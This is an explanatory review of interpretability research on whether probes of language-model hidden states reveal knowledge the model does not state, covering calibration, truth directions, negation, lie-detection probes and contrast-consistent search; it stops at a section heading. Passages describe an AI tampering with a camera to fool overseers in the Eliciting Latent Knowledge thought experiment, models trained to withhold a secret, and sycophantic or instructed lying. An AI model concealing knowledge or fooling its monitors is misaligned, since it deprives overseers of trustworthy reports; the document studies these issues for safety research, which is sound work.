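# Can internal representations reveal what a model knows but will not say?

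## What does it mean to say that a model knows something it does not say?

As a large language model processes text and produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers that users do not ordinarily see. Researchers who train small classifiers on those numbers often find information that the model's answers leave out, such as which of two statements is true, or whether the answer it has just given is wrong. People usually summarize such findings by saying that the model knows more than it says. This loose phrase covers a model that cannot produce a fact it has stored, a model that sounds more certain than it should, and a model that withholds something. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

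Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report an unusually clear case. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, YES or NO. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, and in the other half one small edit, usually a flipped negation, had made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its answers carried no information about validity. But when a simple classifier read the activations in the model's eighteenth layer, it scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one about 96 percent of the time.

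### Hidden states and probes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers in a small model and several thousand in a larger one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which reworks the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the result as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, it is

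h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector for a token after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention adds and m(ℓ) is what the feed-forward network adds. That vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. At the top of the stack the model compares the last token's hidden state with a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

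A linear probe makes the same kind of comparison, but for a question the researcher chooses. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. To train one, a researcher collects examples with known labels (valid or broken, say), runs the model on each, and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token. The researcher then adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions match the labels, without changing the model. The probe is judged on examples it did not see in training. Villuri and colleagues had 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, so they trained on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth, holding out each structure in turn. Through layer 4 the probe scored 0.60 at best, where 0.5 is guessing, and by layer 16 it had levelled off around 0.95. The distinction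 between valid and broken emerges in the middle of the network, which would be odd if the probe were only picking up on the wording.

Barez and colleagues insist that a probe's high accuracy shows only that the property can be decoded from the hidden state. The model may not use the property, since later layers may not depend on it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise. Researchers can check for fitted noise by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how accurate it remains. To show that the model uses the information, they have to erase the direction the probe found, or add it in (which is called steering), and see whether the output changes. Low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may have been too simple to find it.

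The logic case shows how a probe can pick up a property that accompanies the one being tested. When Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises and kept only the candidate conclusion, a probe still scored 0.82. A conclusion can't follow from missing premises, so the probe must have been responding to how plausible the sentence was in itself. When the invalid conclusions kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the score was 0.59 without premises and 0.92 with them. This suggests that the model does compute something about validity, but the headline score of 0.96 also reflects plausibility.

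### What can be read from outside

A user who cannot open the model still has more to go on than the answer.

One signal is token probability, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer as it produced them. This signal is harder to use for open questions, because the probability is spread across different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". It is also not always available. Many commercial interfaces expose about 20 logits per token, according to Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) in *What do your logits know?*, and others expose none.

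Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a way around the problem of wording. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability the model gave to (A), called P(True). If the model produced the proposed answer itself, P(True) works as a self-assessment.

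The remaining signal is stated confidence, where the user asks the model how sure it is and accepts its answer, given as a number or a phrase like "Almost certain". Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, say this method is popular because most deployed models do not reveal token probabilities, and stated confidence requires only text.

Each of these carries only a little of the information in the hidden states. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured this loss in three models that accept images and have 7 to 11 billion parameters. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether a certain object was there. Probes on the hidden states recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. The logits for "yes" and "no" held mostly information relevant to the answer, such as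 how blurred the picture was. A larger set of the top logits held more, such as the material and size of the object in question.

So whether a model "says" something depends on which of these signals one counts as speech. The choice matters in the logic case, where Qwen3-0.6B wrote YES every time, but the difference between its logits for YES and NO was larger for sound conclusions than for broken ones in about 89 percent of pairs. This can be measured without a probe. The model still wrote YES every time because every difference lay on the YES side, on average 4.6 standard deviations from the point where the answer would flip. When Villuri and colleagues moved that point, using one number fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. The probe's advantage over the logits was 0.08 in this model and under 0.01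 in the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. They conclude that most of the supposedly hidden verdict was already in the output probabilities. That seems right for this task, but the task was synthetic, with one-word answers, and they leave open whether the same holds for messier ones.

### Ranking answers and getting the number right

A signal of confidence can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other.

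Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets you would win, with ties counting as half. (The 96 and 89 percent above are AUROCs, with sound and broken conclusions in place of right and wrong answers.)

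Calibration is whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that answers given at 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. To measure it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and lower is better.

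Suppose a model answers four questions. It gets two right, with stated confidence of 0.95 and 0.93, and two wrong, at 0.91 and 0.90. In all four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 1. If all four answers go in a single bin, average confidence is 0.9225 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.42. Accepting only answers with confidence above 0.92 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but a user who took the scores at face value would think each wrong answer had at least a 90 percent chance of being right.

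The table sets this beside two other ways the same four answers might have come out.

| Confidence in the two right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | AUROC | ECE, one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.90 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.95, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Going down the table, calibration improves and discrimination gets worse. The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated and of no use for telling which answers to trust. (One bin is a crude choice, because over- and underconfidence cancel inside it. Kadavath and colleagues used ten.)

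Bad calibration is also easier to fix than bad ranking. With some labelled examples, one can fit a correction that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy, which is called recalibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated on three tasks, and that dividing its logits by 2.5 mostly fixed the problem. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it, and this kind of correction can't help if the signal ranks the answers in the wrong order.

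Calibration and AUROC also vary independently in real systems. When Kadavath and colleagues added worked examples to the P(True) prompt, calibration improved but AUROC mostly did not. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports the reverse for some probes on some datasets, where adding examples to the prompt made the probes more accurate at classifying statements but worse calibrated. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for stated confidence, and call the model reasonably well calibrated. That description is fair, but an AUROC of 0.71 is closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect separation (1.0). A claim that hidden states "beat" a model's self-reports is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure.

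### Three gaps

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that philosophy has no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and they use the word in its everyday sense. Experimenters need a definition they can measure, and they have chosen different ones. Villuri and colleagues say a model knows whatever a linear probe can predict from its hidden states. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, look only at the model's outputs. They say a model "encodes" a fact if it can complete the passage the fact came from, and "knows" it only if it also answers questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. A fact that a probe can predict from the hidden states but that never appears in the model's answers counts as known under the first definition but not the second.

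Calderon and colleagues studied failures of recall, where a model has stored a fact but cannot produce it. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the famous band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, yet could not recall 25 to 33 percent unless they reasoned before answering. Others look for stored facts in a model's hidden states. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a fact as hidden when scores from those states rank its correct answers above wrong ones better than the model's outputs do.

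A model can also give its answer in full but misstate how likely that answer is to be right. Sarfati and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model built to forecast world events was overconfident, while probes on its hidden states gave probabilities much closer to how often its forecasts were right.

A model may also withhold information, meaning that it could produce the information, and uses it elsewhere, but does not give it when asked or gives something else. To study this, researchers build models with a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes several such models, one of them trained on a secret word. To check that this model had learned it, the researchers asked for hints to any word and looked at whether the model kept choosing the secret one. The trained models did about as well on such tests as an ordinary model with the secret written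 into its prompt. Such results are good evidence, from behaviour alone, that a model holds a piece of information.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models in Calderon and colleagues' study had encoded but could not directly recall. Recalibration helps with misstated confidence if the model's ranking of the answers is sound. Neither is an obvious remedy for a model that has learned to withhold what it knows. A probe that finds the right answer inside a model that gave the wrong one does not show whether the cause was failed recall, misstated confidence or concealment. Qwen3-0.6B's errors on the logic problems look most like misstated confidence, since its logits ranked the conclusions sensibly but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Nothing in the result suggests concealment, although the phrase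 "it knew and said YES anyway" could give that impression.

### Two things a probe may predict

Some probes predict whether a statement is true, a label that stays the same regardless of which model reads the statement or who wrote it. Others predict whether the model's own answer to a question will be right, and this can vary between models. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) sets up the simplest version of this second task, in which the probe predicts whether the model's answer will be correct from the hidden state for the question alone. Such a probe can use facts about the question that any model could pick up, such as its subject. It can also use information about the model's own condition, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant memory, and only this would be self-knowledge in any interesting sense.

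Even a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may end up tracking the model's own opinion of its answers instead of their correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and, when asked whether that is correct, assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes". The correct answer is 196, so a probe for correctness should score the model's answer low, while a probe for the model's opinion should score it high. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so ordinary training data barely distinguishes the two probes.

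### The guarded diamond

An older argument raises the same worry about a much more capable system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI contains a predictor that takes in what the camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to a video they like.

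Some of those actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, so that the predicted video looks perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor's computation must contain the information that someone would tamper with the camera, even though the video does not show it. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task as separating cases where the diamond "actually" remains in the vault from cases where it only appears to.

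The obvious fix is to add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident about what happened, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. On the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters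 give identical answers and training does not favor either. Their answers differ once the system finds a trick that people cannot detect, when the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator does not.

To make its argument precise, the 2021 report assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with tidy networks of probabilities. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is contrived, since no real model is so neat, but they doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty any easier to train. They judge a training method by its worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject it. That seems a fair reason to distrust the method, though it doesn't show how often the method would fail. Adding cameras doesn't solve the problem either,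 because a more capable system may find ways to fool those too. Friedl and colleagues have since formalized the problem and proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, even when the feedback contains no errors.

"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking, though the model may represent the fact clearly. A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false is also a simple reporter, so it could likewise learn either of two rules, "this is true" or "people would call this true". Both rules fit the labels equally well wherever the labels are correct. Statements that the model gets right and people get wrong would distinguish the rules, but nobody has reliable labels for those statements.

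## Can a classifier trained on labelled statements find where a model represents truth?

A researcher looking for a model's representation of truth can begin with statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The researcher runs the model on each statement and saves the hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the end of the sentence is the first place where the model could represent whether the whole statement is true. If the hidden states for true statements cluster in one region and those for false statements in another, the direction from the false cluster to the true one is a candidate truth direction.

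There are two common ways to compute it. One, logistic regression, fits a linear probe to the labels. The other, a mean-difference probe, needs no fitting. The researcher averages the hidden states of the true statements, does the same for the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Used as the weights of a linear probe, θ then scores new statements.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, which depended on whether a statement was true and on whether its words were common or rare. Four statements might have these hidden states.

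| Statement | Hidden state | Mean-difference score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, common words | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, rare words | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, common words | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, rare words | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0) and each score is twice the first number. With a cut-off at zero, these scores misclassify the two middle rows. Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and classifies all four rows correctly.

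Yet the mean difference better describes how a false statement differs from a true one. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement with common words gives (3, 2), the true statement with common words. Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which matches none of the four statements. The logistic regression direction is tilted to cancel the effect of word frequency, which helps sort statements but doesn't help turn one into another. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed the mean difference for this reason. To sort data that resemble the training data, they add a correction for the spread of the data, which under certain assumptions recovers the logistic regression boundary.

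### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggested that a model trained to predict text might keep track of truth because this helps it predict the words that follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text often goes on to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to turn to the other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a toy version of this idea, a one-layer network trained on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts. Much later it began to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions improved. Next-word prediction can therefore produce a truth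 direction, at least in text of that kind.

A model could represent a sentence as false and still write it because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, it commits to one token at a time. After "Pluto is the", a model can easily write "smallest", but few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest". GPT-4 completed the sentence by falsely calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

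To test whether hidden states reflect such errors, they assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals, companies and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by taking a value from another row of the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't learn facts about the test topic during training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for LLaMA 2 7B, two open-weight models from Meta. For LLaMA 2 7B, accuracy ranged from 69 percent on elements to 92 percent on cities. When they shuffled the labels, the probe could fit only 62.5 percent of its training data, against 86.4 percent with the real labels, so memorization can't account for much of the result.

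Azaria and Mitchell also compared the probe with asking OPT-6.7B whether each statement was true. Even with five worked examples in the prompt, the model's answers were right only 54 percent of the time. The probe looks good by comparison, but mostly because the model answered so poorly. The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. In the layer that had worked best before, it was 60 percent accurate and tended to call too many sentences true. Moving the cut-off brought the best layer's accuracy to 71 percent. GPT-4, given only the text of the same sentences, judged 84 percent correctly, so a stronger model was more useful for catching the small model's errors than the small model's own hidden states.

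Another problem is that many false statements made by swapping table rows are absurd, such as one about a whale using its long snout to dig for termites. A probe could do well on these by detecting implausible combinations, but a model's own mistakes are rarely so obvious. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more plausible statements, including some based on what the models generate. The earlier findings held up only partly, and the probes still had trouble with model-generated statements.

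### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements in each of their main datasets followed one template, as in "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

Marks and Tegmark took care to separate truth from plausibility. The two often differ in negated sentences. For example, the likeliest country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. For negated Spanish translations, the correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability the 70B model gave it was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either a very likely token or a much less likely one. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable sentences tended to be false. By contrast,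 probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95 percent accuracy in the two larger models. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common on the surface, so this is good evidence that the probes had found something fairly general.

Marks and Tegmark next looked for the hidden states that the model relies on when it judges a statement. They gave it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE toward TRUE. Copying had a large effect in three places. The effects at the city's name and at the final token, where the model is about to answer, were unsurprising. The third place was the end of the statement, over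 its last word and full stop, which Marks and Tegmark interpreted as where the model stores whether the statement is true.

They then edited those hidden states. To each one they added the truth direction, scaled so that the probe would read the average false statement as an average true one. They measured the effect as a share of the distance between the model's normal treatment of false statements and of true ones:

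effect = (D*(false) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), and D* is the same average after the edit. If D were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and D* were 0.56 for false statements, the effect would be 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85. An effect of 1 means the edit makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

In LLaMA-2-13B, a mean-difference direction computed from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when added to false statements about Spanish translations, and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. Logistic regression gave directions that sorted the translation statements about as well, but their effects were only 0.33 and 0.52, roughly what we would expect from the two-number example. The gap was smaller in the 70B model, where the mean difference had effects of 0.81 and 0.95 and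 logistic regression had effects of 0.61 and 1.00.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) has an analogy that explains why such an edit shows more than a good fit does. A forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are not what the uncle believes, because he buys shares on his original tips. A probe's reading could likewise be accurate without being what the model believes, but an edit that changes the model's verdict shows that the later layers depend on something along the probe's direction.

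That something may not be truth, though. The mean-difference direction from the text with no facts in it, which reflects only how likely the last token was, had an effect of 0.70 when turning false statements true and 0.54 when turning true statements false in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark call this surprisingly good and suggest that it worked because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations. On such statements, making a sentence seem more likely has much the same effect as making it seem more true. The truth directions did better, especially at turning true statements false (0.97 against 0.54), but not all of their effect can be attributed to truth.

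### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on ordinary scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 percent of the time on negated facts. That is worse than chance, since about half of the negated statements were true. Even after they added the same facts without "not" to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on negated facts reached only 53 to 60 percent.

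They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training data, and listed candidates including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Marks and Tegmark suggested another candidate, the close association between terms such as "Beijing" and "China", which is just as strong in the false statement "Beijing is not in China".

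But a score well below chance is informative, because a probe that had found nothing would score about 50 percent. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. Along a general direction g, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whatever their wording. Along a second direction f, the sides swap when the statement contains a negation. Leaving out an offset for the topic, a hidden state is then roughly

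h = τg + τπf

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The product τπ has a simple meaning. It is positive whenever the statement would be true with the "not" taken out, so f carries much the same information as Marks and Tegmark's close association.

A mean-difference probe trained on statements without "not" points along g + f, because the true ones sit at g + f and the false ones at −g − f. A true statement with "not" sits at g − f. If g has length 1, the flipping direction f has length s, and the two are at right angles, the probe gives that statement a score of 1 − s², while a true statement without "not" gets 1 + s². False statements get the same scores with the sign reversed. The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if s is less than 1 and gets them backwards if s is greater than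 1.

| Length of f | Score of a true statement without "not" | Score of a true statement with "not" | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | All correct |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Guessing |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | All reversed |

When the training data has equal numbers of both kinds, f cancels out of the averages and the probe points along g alone, which works everywhere. This may also explain why the extra training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. Their 550 negated statements were about 3 percent of the training set, too few to cancel much of f.

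Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a classifier that estimates both directions, using only simple statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that it separated simple true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, and that it detected LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's lies in 52 more realistic scenarios with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for ordinary logistic regression. When a reader asked online whether g was a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several, Bürger replied that his team could not rule out a mixture, because no one can test every kind of statement.

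Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers the general direction dominated and the flipping direction's share shrank. Probes trained on plain city statements matched the predictions in the table. Between layers 4 and 10, they almost always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones (AUROC near 0), but by the middle layers they classified negated statements well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional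 stage in the model's processing.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examined which parts of fourteen small models build the truth direction. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention contributed more to the direction than the feed-forward network did. One layer later, the feed-forward network's contribution opposed the direction. Researchers who probe only one layer may therefore miss the depth at which truth is easiest to read.

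Depth can't fully explain the failures on negations, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on them even though they probed three of the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, where the general direction ought to dominate. Their statements were more varied than a list of cities, and their model was older. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements were more similar across different kinds of statement in larger models. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, these directions were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

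### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two classes has to score every statement on a scale from false to true, even a claim about a town that does not exist. A low score may mean that the model represents the claim as false, or only that the claim is unlike anything in its training data. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone trying to find the limits of a model's knowledge.

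Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), trained a linear probe to sort statements into three classes: true, false and neither. The probe learns from the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement together, because the label applies to the whole statement and the researcher may not know which token's hidden state indicates it. The method also uses held-out examples to determine when a score is too uncertain to assign a label. It did better than earlier probes across sixteen models and three datasets. The models also did not represent true and false as opposite ends of a single line with unfamiliar claims in the middle.

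Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, changed which statements counted as true when training a linear probe and measured how far its boundary moved. They used two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false: familiar ones from fiction and unfamiliar invented ones. Each kind occupied its own region of hidden-state space, apart from the true and false statements. This suggests that hidden states also encode how familiar a claim is, and that a probe with only two classes would conflate familiarity with truth.

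### One direction or many?

In 2026, Poulis and colleagues built harder tasks from the same city facts. A probe trained on single statements still worked on two statements joined by "and", but it failed on counts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on counts over two cities did little better on the five-city lists, with an AUROC of 0.57, although a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82. All the tasks required the same geography, so missing facts don't explain the failure. To judge a count, the model has to compute a running tally, and its hidden states seem to represent the result differently from a fact it can recall.

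The results also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

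Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the angle between two truth directions matters less than it seems. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions and still classify every statement the same way. The ordinary angle between two probes explained 56 percent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to the directions along which the data vary, the angle explained 98 percent. This weakens one argument against a general truth direction. Azizian and colleagues (2025) made that argument in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, based on their finding that probes trained on different tasks point almost at right angles to each other.

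Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user with impressive credentials stated a different one. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. On those reversed labels, a probe that tracked factual truth would score near 0, and one that tracked obedience to the prompt would score near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests these probes tracked neither consistently.

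A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist alongside domain-specific ones, and it is proof in their sense, which concerns only what a probe can decode. But such a probe could succeed even if the model had no shared notion of truth. If truth in geography lay along one axis and truth in ethics along another, a probe pointing halfway between them would classify both correctly. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain their results from adding the directions to the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter Llama while it answered factual questions. Most domain-specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction made them about 7 percent less likely.

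These effects are much smaller than Marks and Tegmark's, which nearly reversed the model's true/false judgments. The two studies used different models and methods, but they also tested different tasks. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model labelled a statement it was given, while Ying and colleagues tried to change which answer a model favored. A model may use a truth direction when asked to judge a claim and rely on it much less when producing one. If so, the probe's reading is better evidence of how the model would grade an answer than of why it gave that answer.

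von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried a harder version of the pretending test. Bürger is one of the authors. They had three models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people had reviewed. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier work failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In that comparison a probe can't succeed just by recognizing that the model is playing a part.

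They call current lie-detection probes "far from reliable" and ask for training data in which truth is no longer correlated with other properties. This was easy for negation, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value. It is much harder for a property like "commonly believed", because researchers lack reliable labels for the statements that people get wrong.

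## Can a model's knowledge be found without telling the method what is true?

When people can't check an answer, a probe trained on their labels may learn to predict what they would believe, like the human simulator in the diamond example. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that truth obeys rules that can be checked without knowing which statements are true. For instance, "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. CCS looks in a model's hidden states for a feature that follows this rule.

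### How the search works

The researcher starts with a list of yes-no questions and writes each one twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves the hidden state at the last token of each. One text is true and the other false, but the researcher does not tell the method which is which.

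The two hidden states also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word would give opposite scores to the two halves of every pair, and would look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. They do the same for the "No" texts:

h̃(yes) = h(yes) − μ(yes)  and  h̃(no) = h(no) − μ(no)

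If a final "Yes" shifts every hidden state by the same amount, this normalization removes the shift.

A linear probe then converts each normalized hidden state into a probability that the text is true, p+ for the "Yes" half and p− for the "No" half. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

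The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would meet this condition. The confidence term, on the right, rules out such a probe because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
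| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The trained probe answers a question by averaging p+ and 1 − p−. In the first row the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

But the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". It stays at 0.05 if the two probabilities in the first row are swapped, so a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong can fit equally well. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which takes one bit from the test labels. In principle, logic can supply that bit. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the joined statement falls is therefore the false side. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge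 and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### What it recovered

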